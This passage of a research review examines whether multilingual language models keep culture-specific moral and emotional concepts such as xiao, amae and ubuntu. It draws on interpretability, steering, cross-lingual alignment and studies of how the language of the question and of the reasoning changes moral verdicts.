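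Only the first column suggests that the other languages moved towards English. The last two would show languages becoming more similar in any shared space, whichever language it favoured. The first column is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the single-language models learned from different kinds of text, as the researchers note. *Double Trouble* (2026), which examines bilingual training, recommends comparing such differences with the variation between models trained on the same language. It also found that adding a second language to the training changed the relations among English concepts, even when the amount of English stayed the same, so the influence can run in both directions.

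The word list also limits the study. Havaldar and colleagues machine-translated it from English, so amae could not appear. The 271 English emotion words became only 210 different Chinese words, so some distinctions were lost before the model processed any Chinese text.

The researchers also tested whether the multilingual model reflects a cultural difference found by psychologists: Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, and shame is more acceptable in Japan. They placed the English and Japanese sentences for "I am proud" and "I am ashamed" on a plane whose axes were valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). As they expected, English pride was slightly more pleasant than Japanese pride, and English shame was slightly less pleasant than Japanese shame. They had also predicted that English pride would be more intense, but it was not, and they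 called the result inconclusive.

GPT-3, which generates text, did no better. After sentences such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers", it did not consistently make "I feel proud" more probable in English or "I feel ashamed" more probable in Japanese. A weakness of this test is that the researchers summed the log probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence, so a language that needs more tokens for the same sentence will tend to get a lower total, whichever emotion the model associates with awards.

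Later work on newer models has found emotion representations that resemble human judgments fairly closely. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the layout of emotions matched people's ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states of Gemma and Llama models into many features. Features common to English and Chinese emotion words predicted people's ratings about as well as all the features did. But a predictor trained on one language did worse on the other, so the models seem to combine shared emotional content with something specific to each language.

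Neither study repeats the test for anchoring to English, and matching human ratings of valence and arousal is a weak standard for a concept like amae. A child's wish for her father to tie her shoe and a quiet evening with a book might both be pleasant and calm. Valence and arousal don't measure whose affection the child is relying on, which is what distinguishes amae.

A model can also represent a cultural difference without using it when it answers. Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CULEMO*, asked models how someone would feel in 400 everyday situations and compared the answers with those of people in six countries. Asking in Hindi without mentioning India worked poorly, and adding that the person lived in India raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 percentage points. When the question named Ethiopia, GPT-4 scored 54% in English but only 29% in Amharic. These models date from 2024 or earlier,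 but the results suggest that asking a question in a person's own language may not bring out what a model has learned about their culture.

### What a nearest English word leaves open

If the English word nearest to xiao in some model is "obedience", the rest of the concept may still be present, just as it may when the logit lens prints that word. An example with invented numbers separates three possibilities. Let $r$, $o$ and $c$ be the vectors for "respect", "obedience" and "care". For simplicity, each has length 1 and is at right angles to the other two. The vector for xiao, also of length 1, is

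$$x = 0.4\,r + 0.5\,o + 0.3\,c + e$$

where $e$ is a remainder at right angles to all three. The cosine similarity between xiao and "obedience" is 0.5, higher than for the other two words. But the three English words account for only $0.4^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.5$ of the squared length. The other half lies in the remainder.

A large remainder doesn't show that the model has kept the concept either, because the remainder might encode only that the word is in Chinese. Let $q$ stand for what "obedience" omits, such as reverence, and $s$ for information about the script. In models A and C, the remainder is $0.5\,q + 0.5\,s$. In model B, it is about $0.71\,s$, which has the same length but contains none of $q$. Each model then judges a son who pays for his parents' care but treats them with contempt.

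| Model | Similarity to "obedience" | Share in remainder | Weight on $q$ | Later layers use $q$ | Judges that the son has failed in xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | – | No |
| C | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | No | No |

All three models have the same nearest English word at the same distance, so a gappiness score could not distinguish them. But only model A can apply the concept, because model B has lost the distinctive content and model C stores it but doesn't use it. To show loss, a researcher therefore has to show that the relevant part of the remainder is absent or unused.

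The size of the remainder also depends on which English words the researcher includes. Adding "reverence", "ritual" and "mourning" would probably shrink it. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a weighted sum of 4,096 linearly independent word vectors can reproduce any vector exactly. A remainder therefore shows only that a short list of English words can't fully reproduce the model's vector for a concept, not that English can't express the concept.

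Evidence from real models also suggests that the words nearest to a vector are a poor guide to its content. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for the same concepts in three models. The relations among concepts were more similar across models than the words each vector made more probable. Very few of the 20 words whose probability a vector raised most in one model were also in the top 20 in another. This overlap was unrelated to how well a concept's relations to other concepts matched across models.

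Conversely, a text can stay close to its original while its relations to other texts change. *Метрики культурно-семантической эквивалентности для больших языковых моделей* ("Metrics of cultural-semantic equivalence for large language models", 2026) describes a test on 483 texts in Russian and 483 in Lingala, a Bantu language of central Africa. A language model translated each text into English and back. The Russian texts remained very similar to their originals but kept their nearest neighbours among the other texts only moderately well. The Lingala texts lost much of their similarity to the originals and many of their nearest neighbours.

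That comparison is somewhat unfair to Lingala. The Russian texts were complete descriptions and stories, while each Lingala text was six consecutive lines from an unpunctuated corpus, which is harder to translate. The test also forces the text through English, so it can't show that a model does the same internally. But it does show that the relationships between meanings can change even when the similarity score is high.

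### Moral foundations as directions

Researchers can also look for moral categories in the hidden states, without starting from words. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They assembled about 200 one-sentence scenes for each foundation, mostly written by a language model and checked by experts, and a similar number about breaches of ordinary social convention. To find the direction for care at each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for contrasting scenes from the average for care scenes, much as researchers do to make a steering vector. They then scored new texts by how far their hidden states lay in that direction.

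Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. All five directions separated the relevant posts from the social-convention baseline in all seven models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, though the weakest separations were only slightly better than chance. Steering with the directions also changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, so the directions affect what the models write as well as describing their states. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the change was roughly proportional to the strength of the steering.

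A probe built from these directions would score a passage about ubuntu, because every hidden state has some component along every direction. The scores for care and loyalty might be high. But the probe reduces thousands of numbers to five and discards anything at right angles to the five directions. No foundation corresponds to the idea that people who brutalise others damage their own humanity, so a passage expressing that idea could get much the same scores as one that merely praised kindness within a group.

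The probe would probably do worse with amae. The child who holds out her foot for her father is neither suffering nor breaking a rule, and her request might not count as a moral matter. If an adult made a similar request of a colleague, Japanese speakers might criticise it as amae, but none of the five categories fits that criticism well. The probe could even give xiao the wrong sign. A son who objects to his father's wrongdoing is doing what xiao requires, but a direction built from scenes of disrespect towards authority might classify him as a violator.

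One of the study's examples shows how its categories limit what researchers can find. The team used sparse autoencoders to find features related to each foundation, and had GPT-5.1 label them from the passages that activated them most. GPT-5.1 could choose only from the five foundations or "none". One feature in Llama-3.1-8B responded to a passage about a Confucian virtue, apparently *ren*, defined there as the good feeling a virtuous person has when being altruistic. GPT-5.1 labeled the feature "care", which was a reasonable choice among those available, but the scheme could not record anything else the feature might represent about *ren*.

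The categories still have some use outside English. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that they predicted models' moral judgments about as well in Chinese as in English. But that result concerns verdicts, and the same verdict can be reached for different reasons. Yu and colleagues say it is unclear how their directions apply to other languages. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suggests that future work look for moral features without fixing the categories in advance, and compare models trained mainly on different languages.

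### The missing test

Searches of recent research found no study that follows ubuntu, amae, xiao or a similar moral term through a model's layers and checks whether it keeps its distinctive meaning. The closest work, by Jung and colleagues, concerns emotions and doesn't test what a model can infer from a word with no close English equivalent.

A direct test could use the inferences that separate each concept from its near-equivalent. For xiao, Chinese speakers would write pairs of stories that differ in one respect. In story 1, a son supports his parents and treats them with reverence. In story 2, he gives them the same money but treats them with contempt, and he follows their instructions in both. The researcher would then ask the model, in Chinese, whether the son is 孝, and separately whether he is 服从, "obedient". Contempt will change the hidden states whichever word the question contains,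 so the useful quantity is the difference between two differences:

$$D_j = \big[h_j(1, \text{孝}) - h_j(2, \text{孝})\big] - \big[h_j(1, \text{服从}) - h_j(2, \text{服从})\big]$$

Here $h_j(1, \text{孝})$ is the state of the last token at layer $j$ after the model reads story 1 and the question about xiao. If the model treats xiao as obedience, contempt should have the same effect in both questions and $D_j$ should be close to zero. The stories and questions are all in Chinese, so a difference in script can't produce the result.

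The researcher would look for a $D_j$ that stays consistent over many pairs of stories, and then remove it from the hidden states to see whether the model's answers change. Three outcomes would be informative:

- If $D_j$ is clear in earlier layers and fades in the middle ones, and the model then judges both words alike, the middle layers have probably merged the concepts.
- If $D_j$ persists and removing it changes the answers about xiao, the model has kept the distinction and uses it, even if the logit lens prints "obedience".
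- If $D_j$ never appears, the model may not have learned the distinction. The researcher could then replace 孝 with a Chinese paraphrase that mentions reverence. If the answers improve, the model can understand the content but doesn't connect it with the word.

Repeating the test in models trained mostly on English, mostly on Chinese and on a more even mixture would show whether the amount of English matters. *Double Trouble* gives a rule for comparing their hidden states, which is to match the models' coordinates at each layer using one set of concepts and then test on a different set. The control words would need to resemble the moral terms in frequency and type. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) found that in the translation model NLLB-200, similarity across languages averaged 0.77 for nouns that refer to people but 0.45 for pronouns and words such as "this".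 A difference between xiao and "flower" could therefore reflect word type rather than culture.

Speakers of each language would also have to answer the questions, because the correct answer is sometimes disputed. For amae, the stories could keep the request the same and change who makes it. Testing ubuntu would require versions in Zulu or Xhosa and English versions that leave the word untranslated. Training data probably contains far more about ubuntu in English than in either of those languages, so models may represent it more fully as an English loanword than as a Zulu word.

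## Experiments that erase or recover cultural content

A model that advises the daughter abroad as though xiao meant only obedience may never have learned the rest of the concept, or may have learned it but failed to use it. In the first case, the model needs more Chinese text. In the second, a better prompt or a small change to its hidden states might be enough. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by training models in ways that worsen their answers about everyday cultural facts, then trying to recover the original answers.

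### What cross-lingual alignment costs

Cross-lingual alignment is training that brings a model's representations of different languages closer together, so that a model that learns a fact in English can also state it in Korean. This works well for facts that are the same everywhere, such as the percentage of water in the human body, but badly for facts that vary by country, such as the emergency number. A model that treats English and Korean alike might tell someone in Seoul to dial 911.

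Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured transfer and localization in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 48 layers. They defined transfer as the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions, and localization as the change on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in particular countries. They removed the country from each BLEnD question, so the model had to infer, for example, that a question in Greek was about Greece. The table gives average percent accuracy across Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

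| Method | How it works | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | – | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| English steering | Adds a vector pointing from other languages towards English, at layer 20 | 59.1 | 47.0 |
| Translated instructions | Trains on 6,000 English instructions and answers, translated into each language | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| Preference training | Uses the same data and rewards answers in the language of the question | 60.8 | 44.3 |
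| Middle-layer alignment | Uses the same data and pulls translated sentences together at layer 24 | 61.2 | 45.0 |

All four methods improved transfer and reduced localization. Preference training did the most damage, at 3.4 points.

Middle-layer alignment shows most clearly how training could erase a moral concept. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_{\text{src}},\, h_{\text{tgt}})}}{\sum_{b} e^{\cos(h_{\text{src}},\, h_b)}}$$

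where $h_{\text{src}}$ and $h_{\text{tgt}}$ are the average hidden states of a sentence and its translation, and $b$ runs over the sentences in the same training batch. The loss falls when translations resemble each other more than unrelated sentences do. Suppose one pair matches a Chinese sentence about a 孝 son with an English sentence about an "obedient" son. The training then rewards the model for making the two states more alike, whether they differ in language or in meaning.

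The measured losses may also have other causes. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for preference training and middle-layer alignment than for training on translated instructions. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so the higher rate may have made the model forget more. The training data also consisted of translated English answers, which could teach a model American habits regardless of how its hidden states changed. Training can weaken cultural understanding even when it doesn't involve several languages. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can happen when training on general language benchmarks updates parts of the model that contain many culture-related neurons.

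Results also differed widely between languages. After preference training, accuracy fell from 38.9% to 31.7% in Arabic but only from 58.6% to 57.9% in Chinese. The Arabic answers scored as correct came from Algeria, so once the country's name was removed, an answer that suited Egypt counted as a mistake. Spanish has the same problem because its answers came from Spain. The test therefore suits Greek or Korean better than languages spoken in many countries.

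### How much steering brings back

To recover the cultural answers, Han and colleagues measured the average difference in hidden states between BLEnD questions that named the country and the same questions without it. They then added this difference to the hidden states as a steering vector. In the unaligned model, adding it at layer 20 raised BLEnD accuracy from 47.6% to 48.7%, while adding it at layer 28 raised it to 55.3%. English steering worked best at layer 20. They conclude that transfer works best in the middle layers and localization in deeper ones, although layer 28 is only slightly past the model's midpoint.

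At layer 20, the English vector and the localization vector lie close to the same line, so adding one interferes with the other. At layer 28, they are nearly at right angles. Han and colleagues therefore added the English vector at layer 20 and the localization vector at layer 28. With this "surgical steering", the unaligned model scored 59.4% on Global MMLU and 55.4% on BLEnD. Most of the improvement came from the localization vector, since the model scored 59.2% and 55.3% with that vector alone.

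After preference training, the localization vector raised BLEnD accuracy from 44.3% to 51.9%, above the original model's 47.6%. But the vector also improved the original model by about 7.6 points, so the aligned model was still 3.4 points behind when both used it. The vector seems to give both models a cue about the country, which the question left out, without undoing the effects of alignment.

Alignment training also made the models choose American or British answers more often when the question was in another language. Surgical steering reduced this by up to 4 percentage points, but the trained models still chose those answers more often than the unaligned model did. Han and colleagues infer that some cultural nuances are "irrevocably lost", but their evidence shows only that these particular vectors did not recover them. Putting the country's name back into the questions would be a simple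 check. If the aligned model then matched the unaligned one, it would still have the knowledge.

### When a model needs to be told the country

GPT-4o answered orange when researchers asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. They measured it by comparing accuracy on English questions that began with a sentence like "I live in Turkey" with accuracy on the same questions in Turkish without that sentence.

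The study tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for Gemma 2 27B. Adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, shrank the gap sharply. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge, but the language of the question was not a strong enough cue for them to use it.

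These results don't show how much the models have learned about each culture. Every question offered two answers, and in the sets about names and cities, one was American and the other local. In the Russian question, for example, a model can correctly choose Sergey over George as a common name "here" just by avoiding the American name. Veselovsky and colleagues also found preliminary evidence for a single vector that moves answers towards the culture associated with the prompt's language. A vector that only moved answers away from American options could produce correct answers to many of the same questions.

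Their experiments with stories provide some evidence against that interpretation. Telling the models where the user lived made their stories more alike and more stereotyped. Steering kept the stories as varied as they were without any cultural prompt, and a language model judge found them less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture. If the judge was right about faithfulness, merely avoiding America would not explain the improvement.

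### Turning features into a cultural vector

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built steering vectors from the features of sparse autoencoders. They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, roughly half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4.1. For each statement they recorded how strongly each feature responded, and they kept the features that were most informative about which country the statement described. Averaging these responses over all the statements about country $c$ gives a prototype $p_c$. To steer towards that country, they subtracted the average prototype of the other 21:

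$$\delta_c = p_c - \frac{1}{21}\sum_{c' \neq c} p_{c'}$$

They then converted $\delta_c$ back into a vector that they could add to the hidden states.

An invented example in their appendix shows what this subtraction does. It has three countries and four features, for rice, baseball, tea and breakfast. Breakfast drops out because people eat it in all three countries. The prototypes for the remaining features are:

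| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

With these numbers, the formula gives $(4.67, -2.17, -0.83)$ for Japan. The vector pushes the model towards rice, away from baseball and slightly away from tea, which is common in Japan but more typical of Britain in this example. The method picks out what distinguishes a country from others, which may differ from what matters most there. Looking after one's parents is central to xiao, but features for it might drop out, as breakfast does, because people in every country do it.

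In the real models, the features that distinguished countries mostly concerned food, places and institutions. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil. India had a feature for its cuisine and institutions, Japan had one for its government, and Russia had one for sanctions. The features that China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand shared were mostly about China.

Khanuja and colleagues tested the vectors on 24 writing prompts, including a recipe for a local dish and a story about a boy and his kite. They compared steering against a prompt that began "I am from" and named the country. Two language models judged which text represented the culture more faithfully and which used rarer cultural concepts, on a scale from globally known to "insider knowledge". Disagreements between the judges counted as ties. In the best configuration, steered texts won 48% of the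 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. On rarity, they won 53% and lost 17%.

Steering helped some countries much more than others. For Thailand, it won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and 22 on rarity. For Egypt, it won only 5 on faithfulness and lost 11, but when the prompt also named the country, it won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the Egyptian vector contains relevant knowledge but does not identify the country clearly enough for the model to use that knowledge.

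No Thai or Egyptian readers checked the texts, and the judging models may share the stereotypes of the models they judged. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues used the lowest steering strength at which the steered texts scored higher than the prompted ones. Unless they chose the strength using different prompts from those in the comparison, the comparison favours steering. Many of the prompts have little to do with culture. An explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old may get a high score for mentioning Thai customs, but a Thai parent might not mention any. The researchers warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

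### Whether cultural circuits follow the language or the country

Models might also store cultural knowledge in parts of the network that work mainly in one language. A model asked a question in Chinese could then fail to use what it had learned about China from English text. In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a division in Gemma 2 2B. They mapped the circuits behind its answers to 50 BLEnD questions, recording which features affected each other and how strongly. They asked about seven countries in seven language varieties, counting British and American English separately.

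To compare two circuits, they gave each link a strength $a_e$ in one circuit and $b_e$ in the other, with zero for a missing link, and computed a weighted Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{\sum_e \min(a_e, b_e)}{\sum_e \max(a_e, b_e)}$$

Overlap scores range from 0, for circuits with no links in common, to 1, for identical circuits. When the country stayed the same and the language of the question changed, for example between English and Korean, the overlap was only 0.01 to 0.03. When the language stayed the same and the country changed, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.60. Cho and colleagues conclude that the language of a question affects the model's internal path more than the culture it concerns does.

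This doesn't necessarily conflict with the shared features that Anthropic and Harrasse et al. found in the middle of their models. A link counts as shared only if it joins the same two features in both circuits, so two circuits with different input and output words can have low overlap even if both pass through the same concept.

A further problem is that the overlap between countries probably reflects the form of the sentence rather than culture. In American English, questions about Spain had an overlap of 0.43 with questions about China, but only 0.19 with questions about the UK. "Spain", "Mexico" and "China" are single words, while "South Korea", "North Korea", "the US" and "the UK" take two. Overlap was 0.30 to 0.56 between countries in the same group and 0.15 to 0.19 between countries in different groups. A similar effect may explain why Cho and colleagues found little overlap between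 questions about the two Koreas when they asked them in Korean, a result that puzzled them. They did not change any of the circuits, so the experiment cannot show which parts the model needs for a correct answer.

### Information that a model holds but barely uses

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, looked for the layers at which social stereotypes affect a model's answers in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one test question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. Asked who was not comfortable using the phone, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

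The researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish stereotyped answers from correct ones using the hidden states of three models. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, but the states' estimated influence on the answer peaked at the last layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. The method itself probably causes some of this late rise in influence, because the state after the last layer fully determines the answer. Even so, a classifier's success in the middle layers is weak evidence that the model uses what the classifier detects.

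Tumurchuluun and colleagues also switched off individual features associated with stereotypes, which sometimes reduced the measured bias and sometimes increased it. For stereotypes about disability, bias increased on average in Llama and decreased in Gemma. Only 6% to 18% of the features they tested had similar effects across languages. A researcher who found a feature for reverence towards parents would therefore still have to test whether strengthening it improved the model's judgments about xiao.

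The layer where steering works best may not be where a model stores its cultural knowledge. Han and colleagues had the most success steering at layer 28 of 48, while Yamamoto and colleagues found culture-related neurons mainly in shallow and middle layers. Suppressing these neurons, which made up less than 1% of the total, cut scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% but barely affected general language tests. The two results are compatible if the model retrieves facts about several countries early on, then uses a cue about the country to help choose between them.

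### Missing or unused?

The size of the test sets provides the best evidence that models hold cultural knowledge they don't use. Han and colleagues tested about 20,000 BLEnD questions in each language. A single vector that raises accuracy by several points over so many questions can't contain all the answers. The model must already have had information that helped, and the vector made the model more likely to use it.

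That information could still be shallow. BLEnD is a multiple-choice test, and at least some of the wrong options are answers from other countries. A model steered towards Greece might choose whichever option looks most Greek without knowing what Greeks usually eat for breakfast. Khanuja and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by having the model write stories, so it has to produce the cultural content itself. But a model can still do well by adding local dishes and festivals to an otherwise American story.

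Some knowledge is also missing from the models. *BertaQA* (2024) tested models on trivia questions in English and Basque. Leading models did well on global topics but struggled with Basque culture, and further training on Basque text helped. Takase and Honda's results for Japanese were similar. The extra text may have taught the models new facts or made facts they already had easier to retrieve, but the first explanation is simpler for a small culture with little presence on the web.

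Steering can therefore show that a model contains cultural knowledge if it restores detailed, correct answers that the vector could not have supplied. A failure does not show that the knowledge is missing, because the researchers may have used the wrong vector or layer. For widely documented countries such as China and Japan, the evidence suggests that models contain much more cultural knowledge than they use by default. It does not establish this for moral concepts, because the tests mostly cover food, names, customs and institutions.

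### What a moral test would have to show

Answering a question about Seoul's emergency number requires only recalling a fact, but applying xiao takes more than knowing that it is a Confucian virtue. Someone who knows that may still misjudge a son who pays for his parents' care but treats them with contempt. To show that alignment erases xiao, researchers would need to test the same model on cases like this before and after alignment. If the aligned model still condemned a son who abandons his parents but no longer condemned the contemptuous son, it would have kept what xiao shares with most ideas of family duty and lost part of what is distinctive about it.

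A test of recovery should use a steering vector made from material unrelated to parents, such as questions about Chinese food or transport asked with and without the country's name. If that vector restored the correct judgment of the contemptuous son, the model must have had the concept already. A vector made from stories about xiao would be harder to interpret, because it could supply the concept.

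Researchers could use the paired stories about a reverent and a contemptuous son to test whether steering adds only stock cultural markers. If the steered model mentions Confucius and ancestral rites in both answers and praises both sons, steering has added only Chinese references. The model should also still be able to present both sides of the Chengdu sisters' disagreement about the care home. If steering towards China made it always side with the more traditional sister, steering would have replaced one distortion with another.

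Country vectors are poorly suited to some of these concepts. Korea and Vietnam also have traditions of filial piety, so subtracting their prototypes from China's could remove what the three share. Ubuntu is even harder to test this way, because Egypt is the only African country among the 22 that Khanuja and colleagues studied, and a vector for South Africa would mix Zulu and Xhosa ideas with those of other South Africans.

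## Whether moral judgments change with the language of the question

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* reports that a language model judged the same family dispute differently in English and Chinese. In the story, a man's girlfriend of six months is pregnant and a recovering addict, and his wealthy parents refuse to support her unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents when given the story in English and sided with them when given it in Chinese.

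Comparisons like this don't require access to a model's hidden states. They also concern moral judgment itself, whereas most experiments on hidden states have used flowers, capital cities or breakfast foods. Their weakness is that two verdicts can differ for several reasons.

If processing other languages through English-like representations also imposes English speakers' norms, a model should give similar moral judgments in every language. If the model has instead learned separate norms from the text in each language, its judgments should differ and follow local opinion. Poor language skill would also make judgments differ, but erratically, and most in languages with little training text.

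| Explanation | Verdicts across languages | Where local and English-speaking opinion differ | Where people everywhere agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot with English norms | Similar | Verdicts follow English-speaking opinion | Few errors |
| Separate norms in each language | Different | Verdicts follow local opinion | Few errors |
| Poor language skill | Different | Verdicts follow neither reliably | Errors in weaker languages |

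These explanations are compatible, since a model might apply English norms to Hindi questions and also misread some of the Hindi. A model that processes other languages through English-like representations need not apply English norms, because it can learn from English text that people in Chengdu and Chicago judge differently. Different judgments in different languages are therefore evidence against the model imposing English norms, but they don't rule out English-like processing.

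### Early tests and plain misreading

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, tested the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and found the direction in which the model's vectors for these questions varied most. This direction ran roughly from bad actions to good ones, and a sentence's position along it gave a moral score, usually between −1 and 1. In English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese, the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.74 to 0.86.

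Some of the multilingual model's scores were badly wrong. The German phrase *Pures Gift* ("pure poison") scored 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English "gift". A German threat to strangle someone scored 0.90, while the English version scored −0.62. No German-speaking community approves of strangling people, and a model trained only on German gave both phrases negative scores, so the positive scores came from misreading the phrases rather than from a cultural difference.

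Hämmerl and colleagues also tested whether scores in other languages were closer to the English scores in a multilingual model. The correlation between German and English scores was 0.89 in separate single-language models and 0.95 in the multilingual one. The correlation between Chinese and English rose from 0.91 to 0.94, but the one between Czech and English fell slightly. Another version of the model, trained on pairs of translated sentences, gave much more similar scores across all five languages. The researchers concluded that this training had more or less removed cultural differences. This fits the later finding by Han and colleagues that cross-lingual alignment weakens local knowledge.

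In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 four dilemmas in English and six other languages. On one dilemma, GPT-4's answer in most of the other languages was the opposite of its answer in English. It gave the same answer every time in some languages, but in Swahili it gave its most common answer in only 57% of runs, which looks more like uncertainty than a Swahili norm.

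Agarwal and colleagues then told the models which value to prioritize, for example loyalty to a friend over professional impartiality. GPT-4 gave the verdict required by the instruction in 93% of cases in English, 87% in Russian, 70% in Chinese and 63% in Hindi. Because the prompt supplied the value, the correct answer did not depend on local norms. But a model might still fail to follow an instruction that conflicts with a norm it has learned, and the researchers could not tell whether the differences came from culture or from poor performance.

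### Separating the language of the dilemma from the language of the reasoning

A model given a dilemma in Chinese usually writes its reasoning in Chinese too, so an ordinary comparison with English changes both the input language and the reasoning language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* added mixed conditions, such as an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning. The instructions told the model that it was a native speaker of one language and thought only in that language.

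The table shows the percentage of verdicts in which Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. The dilemmas are in English and come from Reddit.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma in English** | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| **Dilemma in Chinese** | 57.4 | 30.9 |

An ordinary test would compare only 54.9 with 30.9 and find an unexplained drop of 24 points. With all four numbers, the cause is clear. Write $Y(s,t)$ for the percentage when the dilemma is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $t$. The average effects of the two languages are

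$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(\text{EN},\text{CN}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})| + |Y(\text{CN},\text{CN}) - Y(\text{CN},\text{EN})|\big)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(\text{CN},\text{EN}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})| + |Y(\text{CN},\text{CN}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{CN})|\big)$$

For Ernie, changing the reasoning language moved the rate by an average of 23.9 points, while changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 2.7.

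The study used 847 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a personal conflict and commenters vote on whether they behaved badly. It also used 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark, which the researchers rewrote in the same first-person format. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4, in all four conditions, and four others only with the dilemma and reasoning in the same language.

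Averaged over the nine models, the reported effect of the reasoning language was about twice that of the dilemma's language. The effects were 7.2 and 3.5 points on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.9 and 3.3 points on the Chinese dilemmas.

That ratio is less certain than it looks. Averaging the paper's rates for individual models gives different figures. For the Reddit dilemmas, the effect is 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the language of the dilemma. For the Chinese dilemmas, it is 6.2 and 2.0. The reasoning language still has the larger effect, but the ratio varies. Much of the difference comes from a few models. When the researchers repeated the Reddit test using Google Translate, the averages for eight models were 7.8 and 3.4 points, but excluding Ernie reduces them to 4.9 and 2.9. Four of the eight models were about equally sensitive to both languages, and Claude was slightly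 more sensitive to the language of the dilemma.

The averages also don't show changes that cancel out. If translating the dilemmas turns ten guilty verdicts into innocent ones and ten innocent verdicts into guilty ones, the overall rate stays the same even though twenty people get a different answer. Changing the dilemma language changed 13.3% of Claude's Reddit verdicts, and changing the reasoning language also changed 13.3%. For each of the other models, the two numbers were also similar. On the Chinese dilemmas, Claude, Grok, GLM and GPT-OSS changed more verdicts when the dilemma language changed than when the reasoning language did.

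For an individual user, the language of the dilemma matters about as much as the language the model reasons in. But changing the dilemma's language tends to make some verdicts harsher and others more lenient, which could come from misreading or small differences in wording. Reasoning in Chinese more often shifts verdicts towards leniency, which looks more like the effect of a norm.

The leniency may have more mundane explanations, however. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to accompany more lenient verdicts. The instruction to be a native Chinese speaker may also have prompted the models to play a character. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Some models also did not reason in English when instructed to. Among those that mostly did, the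 ratio on the Chinese dilemmas was 1.6 to 1.

In this study, "reasoning language" means the language of the text a model writes before its verdict. A model that writes its reasoning in Chinese may still have English-like states in its middle layers. The experiment shows that the written language can change verdicts, but it does not directly test whether models process moral concepts through English-like representations.

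### Different verdicts, similar reasons

If Chinese reasoning brought in Chinese norms, it should change which considerations matter most to a model. To check this, the researchers had five language models rate how prominent each of six moral foundations was in every dilemma. The foundations were care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They then fitted an equation to each model's verdicts in each condition:

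$$\log \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1 - P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d\, x_d$$

Here $x_d$ is the rating for foundation $d$, $\beta_d$ measures how much that foundation shifts the verdict towards "wrong", and the constant $\beta_0$ measures the model's general severity. Across the language conditions, the foundations kept nearly the same order of importance (average rank correlation 0.88), but general severity changed with the reasoning language. The researchers concluded that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

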